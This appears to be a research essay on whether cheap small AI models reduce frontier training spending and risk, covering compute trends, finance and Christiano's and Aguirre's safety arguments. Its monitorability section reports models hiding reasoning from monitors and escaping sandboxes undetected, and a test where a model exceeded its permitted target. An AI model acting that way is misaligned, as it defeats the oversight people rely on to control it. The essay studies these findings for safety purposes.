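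OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less computation than GPT-4.5. Post-training had typically taken about 1% as much computation as pre-training, so a developer could triple it and add only 2% to the total. New reasoning methods made that tripling at least as useful as tripling pre-training. Anthropic was ahead in coding, and people had been expecting a model called GPT-5 since November 2023, so OpenAI had reason to release it soon. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI could not have applied the reasoning methods to a model as big as GPT-4.5 in time, because experiments on large models are slow and it did not have enough suitable training data.

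Savings of this kind run out quickly. Suppose pre-training takes 100 units of computation and post-training takes 1. Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers could increase post-training tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training would reach 100 units after eight months, and tripling it from there would raise the total for the run from 200 units to 400. Epoch AI therefore expected training runs to grow again, and predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more computation than GPT-4.5.

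The shortage of large data centres also held developers back. Transformer reported that in 2025 people in the industry thought xAI's Colossus in Memphis was the only single site big enough for a training run of 10²⁷ operations. Other developers would have had to link several sites, which is less efficient. Rohan Pandey, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that people were declaring pre-training finished before the new data centres had opened.

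OpenAI may also have kept GPT-5 small because smaller models are cheaper to run. If so, demand for cheap models reduced the size of a frontier training run, much as the substitution argument predicts. Epoch AI couldn't tell how much this mattered to OpenAI, and noted that OpenAI could have trained a large model and distilled it into a cheaper one. OpenAI's research budget grew even though the training run shrank, so the money apparently went into experiments.

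### The return of pre-training in 2026

The loss figures that OpenAI published for 13 models in November 2026 help show whether the 2025 shift away from scale was lasting or temporary. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, 2026) noticed that GPT-5.2 predicted the test code little better than GPT-4 had almost three years earlier. Apart from GPT-4.5, nearly all of OpenAI's progress in those years came from post-training and reasoning. Pre-training began to improve again with GPT-5.3. GPT-5.5 was about level with GPT-4.5, and GPT-6.2 was far better than either.

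OpenAI expects further new abilities to appear at a loss of about 0.68–0.70, overfeed.news reports. The model that first produced important mathematics had a loss of 0.76. OpenAI would get from there to 0.68–0.70 in five or six months at the pace Cotra and Denain measured after February 2026, or in about three years at the earlier pace.

The flat stretch before 2026 may partly be an artifact of how OpenAI measured its models. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI changed how its models split text into tokens. The newer method produces fewer, longer tokens, which are harder to predict. If OpenAI didn't correct for the change, the later models would look worse than they were. Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies AI, suspected that OpenAI's measurement method produced the shape of the curve. Mowshowitz doubted this, though OpenAI acknowledges that it tested on a small amount of text.

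The acceleration also doesn't require a new discovery. On the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pre-training for two years and then caught up. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described a model from about March 2026, code-named Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. In the meantime, OpenAI had gained many more chips than its training runs were using. In gw's account, OpenAI fixed its pre-training problems, applied the research it had saved up and then ran several larger training runs in quick succession.

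An unused stock of easy improvements like this is called an overhang. "Meek Models" assumes that better chips and algorithms together multiply the effective compute each dollar buys by 3.9 every year. At that rate, if a developer keeps its largest run at the same cost for two years, the same budget will then buy about 15 times as much effective compute. Such a pause therefore delays a stronger model but also makes it cheaper to build, and the developer can catch up quickly once it starts scaling again.

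None of this directly measures spending on the largest runs. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) wanted to see the same chart with training computation on the horizontal axis, but OpenAI did not provide that. Better data or algorithms could have lowered the loss without a bigger run, so Epoch AI's prediction about GPT-6 remains unconfirmed. Anthropic's loss has also fallen over time, according to *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), so OpenAI is not the only developer still improving its base models. 2025 looks much more like a pause than a lasting turn towards small models. Developers had found a cheaper way to make progress, and many of the big data centres were unfinished. Pre-training improved rapidly once both of those things had changed.

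### Microsoft and Meta

For a while, Microsoft chose not to compete to build the most advanced models. In April 2025 the head of its AI division, Mustafa Suleyman, told CNBC that Microsoft's own models would stay three to six months behind the best ones because it was cheaper to let others go first. Microsoft could wait because it had the right to use OpenAI's models in its products. Its agreement with OpenAI also barred it from pursuing artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can do) on its own. A new agreement in October 2025 removed that restriction, and the following month Suleyman announced a team to work on superintelligence.

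Microsoft's earlier policy shows that a company can save money on training by following closely behind the leader. The policy is poor evidence about small models, because Microsoft was relying on a partner's large ones and abandoned the policy once it was free to train its own. Microsoft's capital spending also rose by 56% in 2025, so staying behind the frontier in training didn't mean building fewer data centres.

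Platformonomics describes another pause at Microsoft in late 2024. The company slowed construction, gave up leases on several gigawatts of data-centre capacity and told investors that spending would grow more slowly. It reversed that guidance a quarter later. The pause began before R1, while Microsoft was renegotiating its relationship with OpenAI, so cheap Chinese models are very unlikely to have caused it.

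In April 2025 Meta announced Llama 4 Behemoth, a model with nearly two trillion parameters. Epoch AI estimates that training it took more than three times as much computation as training GPT-4. The model still didn't clearly beat the best models from other companies. Meta was disappointed, put off the release, and set up a new research group.

After an expensive failure, Meta planned to spend about twice as much in 2026 as in 2025 rather than settle for good small models. In October 2026 it introduced Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full as its most capable models so far, and it soon added Muse Ember, a cheap model. The testing company Artificial Analysis scored Ember at 36 and Wonder at 44, and Ember cost about a fiftieth as much per task. Meta told investors that its Muse products need a lot of computing to run, but that it expected to make them more than ten times as cost-efficient within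 a year. It is counting on efficiency to make large spending profitable, as the proliferation argument supposes, but it hasn't yet earned that profit.

### Makers of cheap models that scaled up

DeepSeek R1 had 671 billion parameters in total. Other Chinese developers soon released strong open-weight models, including Alibaba's Qwen3, Moonshot's Kimi K2, Z.ai's GLM-4.5 and MiniMax's M2. Kimi K2 had about a trillion parameters, and a year later Kimi K3 had 2.8 trillion. Parameter counts don't measure training cost, but Moonshot clearly used its success to build a larger and more expensive model.

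Moonshot's K3 came close to the best closed models, so the frontier had gained at least one serious competitor, though other Chinese developers remained further behind. This is some of the best evidence that proliferation increases the number of developers. The change should not be credited entirely to R1, since Moonshot was founded in 2023 and was already training large models before R1.

A shortage of chips limited Moonshot more obviously than a lack of money or customers did. Taboga notes that the company had too few to serve everyone who wanted K3. Chips that are serving customers can't be used for training, so a popular model can delay the next one when a company can't buy more hardware. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had similarly said in a 2024 interview that his company's problem was US restrictions on advanced chips, not money. With fewer restrictions, success with cheap models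 might have led to larger training runs sooner.

### Anthropic's delay

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had postponed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, to January. The company wanted time to improve its security and its alignment work, which aims to make models behave as their developers intend. Amodei said no particular incident had prompted the delay, and smaller research projects continued. Anthropic's revenue was still growing quickly and it had plenty of cash, so weak demand is unlikely to explain the delay.

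More delays like this could make future spending harder to interpret. Pachocki published OpenAI's loss figures partly to propose common limits, which each developer would promise not to cross until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Kaplan is willing to work on shared measures but points out that loss doesn't measure anything a model learns in reinforcement learning. If developers adopt limits of any kind, the largest training runs may stop growing for reasons unrelated to small models.

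### Why spending rose

Spending rose while small models improved, but it may have risen for other reasons. Many developers believe they are close to artificial general intelligence or something beyond it. Altman wrote in 2025, as quoted by Wiesner and colleagues, that he wanted a factory that could produce a gigawatt of new AI infrastructure every week. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) estimates that a one-gigawatt site costs $41 billion. At that price, Altman's goal would cost about $2.1 trillion a year, nearly three times what the four big builders plan to spend in 2026. Current sales alone would not justify that spending.

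The cloud companies explain their spending in more ordinary terms. Fitzgerald counted no mentions of superintelligence in Amazon's or Google's results for the third quarter of 2026. Amazon said it expected its cloud business to grow by more than 40% a year in 2027 and 2028. Executives naturally talk to shareholders about revenue rather than distant hopes, but these companies also have customers waiting for capacity. Belief in general AI probably explains more of the spending on training than of the spending on data centres.

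Competition between governments could have raised spending too. The United States has restricted chip sales to China since 2022, and politicians in both countries describe AI as a race. The effect of this competition is hard to separate from that of cheap models. President Trump called DeepSeek's success a "wake-up call" for American industry on the day Nvidia's shares fell. If R1 alarmed politicians and they then made it easier to build data centres, the extra spending would be part of the proliferation effect, and controlling for state competition would remove some of that effect.

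Cheap credit is a weak explanation for the growth in capital spending up to 2025. That year the four companies' operations brought in about $580 billion in cash. Their capital spending was $416 billion, or 72% of that, so they could have paid for all of it without borrowing. Van Nieuwerburgh expects capital spending by the same four companies and Oracle to exceed their operating cash flow for the first time in 2026, so more of the money is coming from leases, joint ventures and private lenders.

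The four companies' combined free cash flow, which is the cash left from operations after capital spending, fell from $209 billion in the year to September 2025 to $62 billion a year later. Alphabet's was −$9.1 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Gerut (2026) in *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion*. Interest rates were also rising, and the companies still planned to spend more in 2027. If they later cut those plans, borrowing costs could be the reason, even if cheap models had taken no business from them.

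AI's own contribution to research gives developers yet another reason to buy computing. In November 2026 METR estimated that Anthropic's research had sped up over the past year and that AI itself accounted for 80% of the acceleration. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, thinks AI's direct share was below half, because Anthropic would have had good reason to buy more computing as its researchers became more productive. The analysis uses a simple model by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

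progress ∝ *L*^0.55 × *K*^0.45

Here *L* is the amount of research work done by people and AI together, and *K* is the computing available for experiments. If AI doubles *L* and *K* stays the same, progress becomes about 1.46 times as fast. Each unit of computing also becomes more useful, because researchers have more ideas to test on it. If every unit of progress is worth the same amount to the developer, its best response is to double *K* too, which makes progress twice as fast as it was originally.

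A developer in this position would spend more on research even if cheap models took some of its customers. The extra money would go mainly to experiments, and companies with the strongest models would benefit most. This cause may become more important than the others if AI takes over more of the research, but it can explain little of the growth in 2023 and 2024, when models were much less useful to researchers.

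### Comparing companies with different exposure

To separate the effect of cheap rivals from these other causes, researchers could compare developers that stood to lose different amounts of business to them. Before a release such as R1 or K3, they would work out what share of each developer's sales came from tasks the new model could do about as well. Afterwards, they would compare how much the more exposed and less exposed developers increased their spending on research computing. Anything that affected all of them equally, such as interest rates or rising optimism about AI, would cancel out.

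Suppose the more exposed developers increase their spending from $4 billion to $8 billion, and the less exposed ones from $5 billion to $12.5 billion. The first group's spending doubled while the second's grew 2.5-fold, so the ratio of their growth is 0.8. This suggests that cheap rivals left the exposed developers' spending 20% lower than it would otherwise have been, even though both groups spent more. If the less exposed developers had gone from $5 billion to only $8 billion, the ratio would be 1.25, which would suggest a proliferation effect of 25%.

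OpenAI and Anthropic offer a rough version of this comparison. Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses that pay by use and can switch easily. OpenAI earns more from consumer subscribers, who have less reason to switch when the price per token falls. Anthropic is therefore probably more exposed to cheap rivals, yet its spending on computing has grown about fourfold a year, compared with threefold at OpenAI. That fits a proliferation effect, but the difference could also be explained by Anthropic's smaller starting base or its faster customer growth.

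A larger study would face similar problems. There are only a handful of frontier developers, and most keep their research budgets secret, though Anthropic's share listing has made some of its figures public. Google's other income makes it less exposed than Anthropic, but also less dependent on lenders. Google would also react to anything OpenAI did in response to a cheap rival, so even the less exposed group would be affected. Because data centres take years to build, researchers would need to look at new contracts and planned training runs instead of quarterly spending.

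Researchers could also compare different kinds of AI, much as Branstetter and his colleagues compared different areas of medicine. Cheap open-weight models for text, images, speech and video became good at different times, so researchers could check whether investment in each kind changed soon afterwards. But one large training run now often produces a model that handles text, images and program code together, so nobody can say how much of its cost belongs to each. The method would work best for companies that make only speech or video models, but their training runs are much smaller than those at the frontier.

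## Whether a shift to small models would lower the danger

Lower spending on the largest training runs would make AI less dangerous only if whatever replaced those runs was safer. Small models are safer in some ways. For example, they usually have to write out more of their reasoning to solve a hard problem, so people can check it. But people can run many of them on their own machines, where no developer can see what the models do.

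### Agents built from weaker models

The best-known version of the safety case comes from Paul Christiano, who used to lead alignment research at OpenAI. In 2023 he was defending a fairly narrow proposal. A team at his research centre tested how well AI agents worked, and he wanted it to publish more of its findings, even though developers could use them to build better agents. Part of his defence was that better agents might be good for safety. In outline, he argued:

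1. An agent's usefulness depends on its model and on how its designers divide up the work. With a better design, a weaker model can reach the same usefulness.
2. A weaker model is less likely to be deceptive, meaning that it behaves well in training only because this serves some other aim. Christiano thought this risk grew with the complexity of whatever developers train as a single unit.
3. If the agent works in steps that people can understand, they can see what it is doing and why. The agent can also choose steps that a person would approve of, so its designers don't have to give it a numerical target that it could reach by cheating.
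4. At any given level of usefulness, an agent that relies more on its design and less on the size of its model is therefore safer.

Nvidia's researchers recommended a similar structure to save money, with cheap models doing the routine steps. But the safety benefit Christiano described comes from limited models and readable steps, and using cheap models doesn't guarantee either.

Christiano also worried about an overhang. Companies were spending billions of dollars on larger models, and if they spent only millions on agent design, many easy improvements to agents would remain. Someone could later make them quickly, and AI would improve faster than people could prepare for. If existing models could already do transformative work inside a well-designed agent, he thought the most important task would be to notice this and slow down progress beyond GPT-4. That comes close to a safety argument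 for substitution, because society would get the benefits from models it already had.

The drawback was that successful agents would draw more money into AI and leave less time to prepare. Christiano tentatively guessed that better agents would do more good than harm. But he strongly discouraged people from trying to make AI safer by improving agents, partly because commercial developers would make the same improvements anyway.

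### What a day gained now is worth

Christiano put rough numbers on the overhang argument. He guessed that speeding up AI progress by one day through better agents would slow later progress by half a day, because later developers would find fewer easy improvements left. If moderately powerful systems would otherwise have arrived on day 1,000 and dangerous ones on day 2,000, they would instead arrive on day 999 and day 1,999.5. People would have one day less before the first systems arrive, but half a day more between the two.

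He also guessed that a day in the later period was worth about twice as much as a day now, and in many cases much more. Researchers would be able to study systems closer to the ones they worry about, and governments respond mainly to what AI can already do. If *k* is the part of a day that comes back and *m* is the value of a later day compared with a day now, the net value of a one-day speed-up is

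*km* − 1

With *k* at 0.5 and *m* at 2, this is exactly zero. Christiano was sympathetic to any value of *k* from 0 to 0.9, which gives the following results, measured in present days:

| Part of a day that comes back, *k* | Later day worth the same (*m* = 1) | Worth twice as much (*m* = 2) | Worth four times as much (*m* = 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | +1 |
| 0.9 | −0.1 | +0.8 | +2.6 |

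At Christiano's guess for *m*, speeding up switches from harmful to helpful near the middle of his range for *k*. If every value in that range were equally likely, speeding up would lose a tenth of a day on average. If a later day is worth four times as much, speeding up helps whenever *k* is above 0.25. Nobody has measured *k* or *m*, so the calculation mostly shows why Christiano was unsure. It also leaves out any safety benefit from readable steps, which he thought was large.

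The value of *k* depends on what gets faster. Christiano thought it was highest in neglected fields, where investment can easily grow later. For computing power he thought it was well below zero, meaning that a one-day speed-up now would bring dangerous systems forward by more than a day. He also thought the overhang argument applied less to making models more efficient than to designing agents, which weakens it as a reason to develop small models. Agents are now among the main products of OpenAI and Anthropic and are no longer neglected, so by Christiano's reasoning *k* for agents has probably fallen since 2023.

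Some easy efficiency gains may remain in training. Mertens and colleagues compared models from the same developers, adjusting for release date and computation. Models at the 90th percentile used computation 41 times as efficiently as those at the 10th. Some of that gap must come from models built for purposes the test doesn't measure, but companies evidently don't get the same efficiency from every model they train.

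### Objections to the trade

Several commenters on Christiano's post doubted that agents would keep working in readable steps. One wrote that splitting a task among separate calls to a model hardly ever helped in 2023, and expected developers to train agents end to end, rewarding them for completing long tasks in complicated environments. Because such training rewards the result rather than the method, it does little to keep the steps readable. Another commenter pointed to Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft, as a case where careful design clearly helped.

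Christiano replied that much of models' skill came from imitating human steps, and was willing to bet that this would continue. He expected a growing gap between what a model could do in one go and what it could do by writing out its reasoning and using tools. But he expected written reasoning to become a less faithful record for problems of any fixed difficulty, because models would learn to solve those problems in one go.

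A few months earlier, researchers at Conjecture, an AI safety startup, had objected to similar reasoning in Christiano's earlier writing about training methods. They argued that developers can't remove an overhang without discovering new abilities sooner. For years, only a small circle of people who played with a text game knew the trick of asking models to reason step by step. Once it became public, companies trained models to do it, and the models' abilities improved a lot. Conjecture thought the idea's slow spread had been useful because it delayed this progress.

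The Conjecture researchers also distrusted the excuse that someone else would soon have made the same discovery. They argued that so few people worked at the cutting edge that even obvious ideas could go undiscovered for a while, and that many small accelerations would add up if every safety researcher used this excuse. People can gain money and prestige by advancing AI, and one group can do it without anyone else's agreement, so the researchers wanted overwhelming evidence before anyone advanced AI in the name of safety.

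They added that small early gains compound like interest. A safety researcher at DeepMind replied that the time saved doesn't compound, even if ability grows exponentially. If ability doubles every year, a sudden 10% gain brings every later milestone forward by ln 1.1 / ln 2 years, or about 50 days, whether the milestone is one year away or ten.

The objection is stronger if AI speeds up its own development. Suppose ability *C* grows at a rate proportional to *C*², so that the time left until it becomes infinite is proportional to 1/*C*. A sudden gain of 10% then removes about 9% of the remaining time, which is 11 months if ten years remain but 33 days if one year remains. Real progress won't follow such a simple formula, but METR's finding that AI sped up Anthropic's research makes this version of the objection more plausible than it was in 2023.

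### Whether the steps are still readable

A language model does a limited amount of computation for each token. Writing out intermediate steps lets it use one result to work out the next, so a model that has to write in order to solve a hard problem leaves a record, called a chain of thought, that people or other models can check. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni, Barnes and colleagues (2025) recommended checking this record for signs that a model intended to misbehave. They warned that the opportunity to do so might be fragile and asked developers to consider how their decisions would affect it.

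By late 2026 the record was becoming less reliable. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, has tracked several properties that help monitors catch misbehaviour. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that many of these properties are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

In one test, models had to solve mathematics problems without writing any steps. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study. Earlier models could only solve problems that would take the student about six minutes. Recent models were also better at following researchers' instructions to leave specified content out of their written reasoning, though they struggled to keep this up over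 tens of thousands of words.

Christiano's forecast of a growing gap could still be right, since the problems a model can solve with written reasoning may have got harder even faster. But for safety, how much a model can do without writing matters more than the gap. A model that can do 40 minutes' worth of thinking without writing anything might plan something harmful that way, even if it could do much more in writing.

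The institute also told models to try to escape a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a program can reach, while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with under 15% for earlier models. Mythos refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all its runs. Researchers tested a pre-release version with its safeguards turned off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions, so monitors still help, but checking actions alone doesn't make up for losing readable reasoning.

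AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) notes that developers typically use one frontier agent to monitor another. A shift to small models would presumably affect the monitors too, and a weaker monitor might miss more.

Some of this evidence favours small models. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), OpenAI reports that models with lower pre-training loss reason better without writing, and expects models to become harder to monitor as they grow more intelligent. In the LessWrong post *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collected further evidence of the same relation. Small models usually have a higher loss than large ones from the same period, so they should need to write down more of their work. In an earlier study of two families of open-weight models, OpenAI also found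 that larger models were somewhat better at controlling what they wrote in their reasoning, though the effect tapered off at larger sizes.

Christiano still seems right that, at a given level of usefulness, an agent built from weaker models that reason at length is probably easier to check than a strong model that answers immediately. But there are three reasons to doubt that developers would keep small models that way.

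Methods that lower a small model's loss should also improve its silent reasoning. If a developer matches last year's frontier loss with a tenth of the computation, the resulting model may have the same monitoring problems as last year's frontier models.

Developers can also build silent reasoning into a network's design. As draganover notes, GPT-6 Astra is reportedly a looped transformer, which passes information through the same layers several times before producing a token. This adds computation without adding parameters. The Tiny Recursive Model works similarly, and its intermediate results while solving a Sudoku are lists of numbers that nobody can read as text. That model is harmless, but it shows that small size doesn't guarantee readable steps.

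Finally, a cheap model costs even less to run when it writes less, so competition on cost could lead developers to shorten the reasoning that safety researchers want to read. Distillation may add to the problem, since OpenAI found that training on model-generated text can make a model better at controlling its written reasoning.

Training can also make a model's reasoning easier to monitor. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an extra stage of post-training that rewards a model when its written reasoning carries information about its final output. They tested it on three models whose reasoning had become less useful to monitors, in one case because training had compressed it, and monitoring improved in all three. It also helped monitors predict unsafe answers from models whose reasoning had not been degraded. If the method works on larger models, developers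 could recover some readability without switching to smaller ones, and the safety advantage of small models would shrink.

Weaker models aren't always better behaved. OpenAI tested whether models would go beyond the target they had permission to work on when a task was difficult or impossible. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the older GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without the safeguards used in its public version, while Astra never did. This is only one test, run by the company that sells the model, but if Astra does stay within its limits more often, replacing it with a weaker model could increase everyday accidents. Astra could also do the most reasoning without writing it down in AISI's tests, so an outsider would find it harder to check why it behaved so well.

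### Limiting size by law

Some people want to deliberately move investment towards safer systems. Benjamin M. asked on the Effective Altruism Forum why nobody tried to shift money into narrow AI, given that the dangerous abilities are supposed to come from general-purpose agents. In Keep The Future Human's *Engineering the future*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre proposes laws that would do this.

Aguirre wants to stop developers from building systems that are highly autonomous, general and capable all at once. He worries least about systems with only one of these properties, such as a bidding program, a small language model or the Go program AlphaGo, and thinks those with two need a lot of care. A cap on computation would help prevent systems with all three, and Aguirre expects companies to respond by making smaller models better, more varied and more specialised. He notes that companies were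 already moving in this direction through distillation because inference is expensive.

In the market version of the substitution argument, large runs shrink because small models succeed. A cap would shrink the large runs first, by law, and money would then move to small models whether or not customers would have switched on their own. Aguirre also expects smaller models to need huge amounts of specialised hardware, so total capital spending could stay high even if the largest runs shrank. He thinks a cap would encourage developers to build large systems from separate, understandable parts, as Christiano hoped they would, because they could no longer build one enormous network.

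A fixed cap on training compute gets weaker as algorithms become more efficient. "Meek Models" assumes that algorithms improve 2.8-fold each year. At that rate, a training run at the same legal limit would have about 170 times as much effective compute after five years. Regulators would have to keep lowering the limit or use a different measure. A METR employee quoted by thezvi prefers perplexity (a measure of pre-training loss) to compute alone, because much of the recent acceleration seems to have come from using compute more efficiently.

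A cap could also create an overhang. Chips would keep improving while it held, and companies might keep buying them to serve customers. If the law lapsed or a government ignored it, a developer could combine years of improvements in methods with a far larger supply of chips and move ahead very quickly. The years of delay might still outweigh the harm from that later jump, but the cap would depend on lasting enforcement.

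### Whether tools stay tools

A reply to Benjamin M. pointed to a 2016 argument by the writer Gwern Branwen that tools tend to become agents because agents are worth more to their owners. A program that only gives advice has to wait for a person to read the advice and act, so a competitor who lets the program act directly will be faster and cheaper. An agent can also learn more effectively because it can choose which data to collect or which experiment to try next.

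Aguirre concedes that it may be hard to build a very general and capable system that people can't easily turn into an autonomous one. His suggestions include training models that have little ability to plan or that avoid questions about what to do. He also observes that even a narrow job can require broad knowledge. For example, a small model can drive a car fairly well, but driving reliably enough for public roads takes a lot of understanding of the world.

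The market for small models supports Gwern so far, because these models have become more autonomous. Nvidia's researchers recommended small models specifically as parts of agents, and buyers use cheap models for programming, where agents do much of the work. But business use drops at weekends, which suggests that people still direct most of these agents.

Another objection is that useful narrow systems haven't stopped laboratories from pursuing general ones. In an older forum discussion, one participant called the assumption that they would "visibly false", because several laboratories said openly that they wanted general AI and had investors willing to pay for it. Another participant thought the answer depended on the price. Laboratories might spend $100 million on general AI just for the prestige, but they would be less likely to spend $1 billion if the $100 million models had failed commercially.

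Frontier runs have since reached about $1.5 billion by Matsuoka's estimate, but the earlier models sold well, so this commenter's condition never applied. The closest thing to a test is Meta, which roughly doubled its capital spending plans after its disappointment with Llama 4 Behemoth. That suggests a commercial failure might not deter further investment, at least at a company with plenty of other income. It also strengthens Aguirre's case for a law, which doesn't rely on useful tools making companies lose interest in general AI.

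### The dangers of small models

Cheap models can give more people dangerous abilities, especially when developers publish the parameters. Aguirre gives the example of chemical weapons. A malicious person with enough money could already hire chemists to design a weapon, but few malicious people have the money, and those who do would struggle to find a team willing to do something so plainly criminal. A capable and obedient model could remove both obstacles.

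A developer that runs its own model can refuse requests, look for suspicious patterns and close accounts. Once people can download a model, they can usually remove its safety training, and nobody can recall it. Suppose one user in a million tries to do serious harm. A closed model with 100 million users would have 100 such users, and if its developer stops 95% of them, five remain. An open-weight model with a tenth as many users would have only ten, but there would be no safeguards to stop any of them.

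A recent hacking test suggests that new abilities of this kind still appear first in frontier models. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated attack on a well-defended network with no planted weaknesses. The two newest OpenAI models, with their safeguards against hacking turned off, broke into the network in every completed run. GPT-5.6 Sol, which came out in July, never succeeded. If development had stopped at GPT-5.6 Sol, this ability would probably not exist yet.

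Open-weight models may gain similar abilities within months, if they catch up in hacking as quickly as they have on general tests. The danger would spread further once someone distilled the skill into a model that runs on an ordinary computer.

Laws that rely on training compute can miss small, capable models. The European Union's AI Act, as passed in 2024, presumed that a general-purpose model posed a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, although officials could also designate models below that threshold. The computation needed for a modest test score had fallen about 50-fold among major developers, and Mertens and colleagues found a nearly 8,000-fold drop when they included smaller developers. These figures would differ for higher scores or for dangerous skills. But if the 50-fold reduction applied to a dangerous skill that once took 10²⁵ operations, a developer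 could later reach it with 2 × 10²³, far below the threshold.

Distillation makes the gap larger. In the earlier example with a teacher and one student, training the student took only 6 of the 146 units of computation, so a rule that counted only the student's own run would miss about 96% of the total. Specialised biological models like AlphaFold can also fall well below any computation limit designed for chatbots. Rules based on tested abilities would cover more of these cases, but regulators would have to test many more models and know which abilities to look for.

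Large numbers of small models might also cause harm that none of them could cause alone. Responding to the idea of replacing general AI with many separate services, one commenter pointed out that some catastrophe scenarios require only competent, autonomous services and no single powerful agent. When inference is cheap, people can afford to run thousands of agents at once. If each agent writes out its reasoning, people could in principle inspect all of it, but they would probably have to hand most of the reading to other models.

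These dangers mostly involve misuse, while Christiano and Aguirre worry more about AI systems that escape human control. A shift to small models could reduce the danger of losing control but increase the danger of misuse. Because open-weight models lag behind the strongest models, defenders have some time to use the strongest models to repair weaknesses before attackers get similar models. If frontier training stopped, open models would close that gap, but they would have fewer new abilities to copy.

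### Deciding whether to publish an efficiency method

Suppose a researcher finds a way to train a model of a given ability with half the computation. Publishing the method would help make small models cheaper and, through the access effect, more widely available. Frontier developers who don't already use the method would also get twice the effective compute for their money. Under the earlier budget calculation, the largest model would get stronger even if its developer spent less.

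Christiano's argument gives only weak support for publishing. He was defending the release of test results and some details of agent design, and he thought information about AI's abilities helped society prepare five to ten times as much as it harmed by speeding up progress. A training method does little to inform the public. If *s* is the safety benefit of the method, measured in the same units as before, one day of acceleration is worth accepting only if

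*km* + *s* > 1

An efficiency method probably has a lower *k* than the 0.5 he guessed for agents. If *k* is 0.2 and a later day is worth two days now, *s* would have to exceed 0.6. A method that helped weak models work in readable steps might have an *s* that high. A method that helped every model reason silently could have a negative *s*, so the researcher should measure how the method affects written reasoning before publishing it.

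The effect of publishing a method also depends on how soon others would find it. If a frontier laboratory would have discovered it a month later, publication can speed that laboratory up by at most a month. Publication may help poorer developers for much longer, because the laboratory might have kept the method secret. Conjecture's researchers would distrust the argument that others would soon find the method anyway, since a researcher who wants to publish has a motive to believe it. They would keep the method private unless the case for publishing was overwhelming.

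Without the cap that Aguirre proposes, the method speeds up the race towards general AI that he wants to stop. If a cap were in place, developers could use the method to build more capable models legally, so regulators would need to know about it and perhaps lower the limit. Aguirre would presumably welcome a method that helps only specialised tools, but Gwern's argument makes such a method less reassuring, because buyers would have a reason to turn those tools into agents.

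If misuse is the main worry, it matters who gains the most from a new method. A method that works only with a huge budget helps frontier developers and few others. One that trains a capable model on a handful of chips could help people unknown to regulators, though it would also help universities and companies that can't afford frontier prices. Giving the method privately to one frontier developer would avoid this spread, but it would strengthen that developer.

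OpenAI faced a related choice when it published its loss figures. Pachocki acknowledged that the figures would show competitors more clearly where OpenAI stood, but thought the need for shared safety measures outweighed this. OpenAI released the measurements but kept its training methods secret. A commenter on Christiano's post had suggested going further by publishing only the best score on each task across all models, so that companies couldn't use the tests to advertise.

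A researcher with a more efficient method could similarly report how much computation it saves without revealing how the method works. Regulators would then know how much a limit on computation had weakened, but rivals would also know that such a saving was possible.
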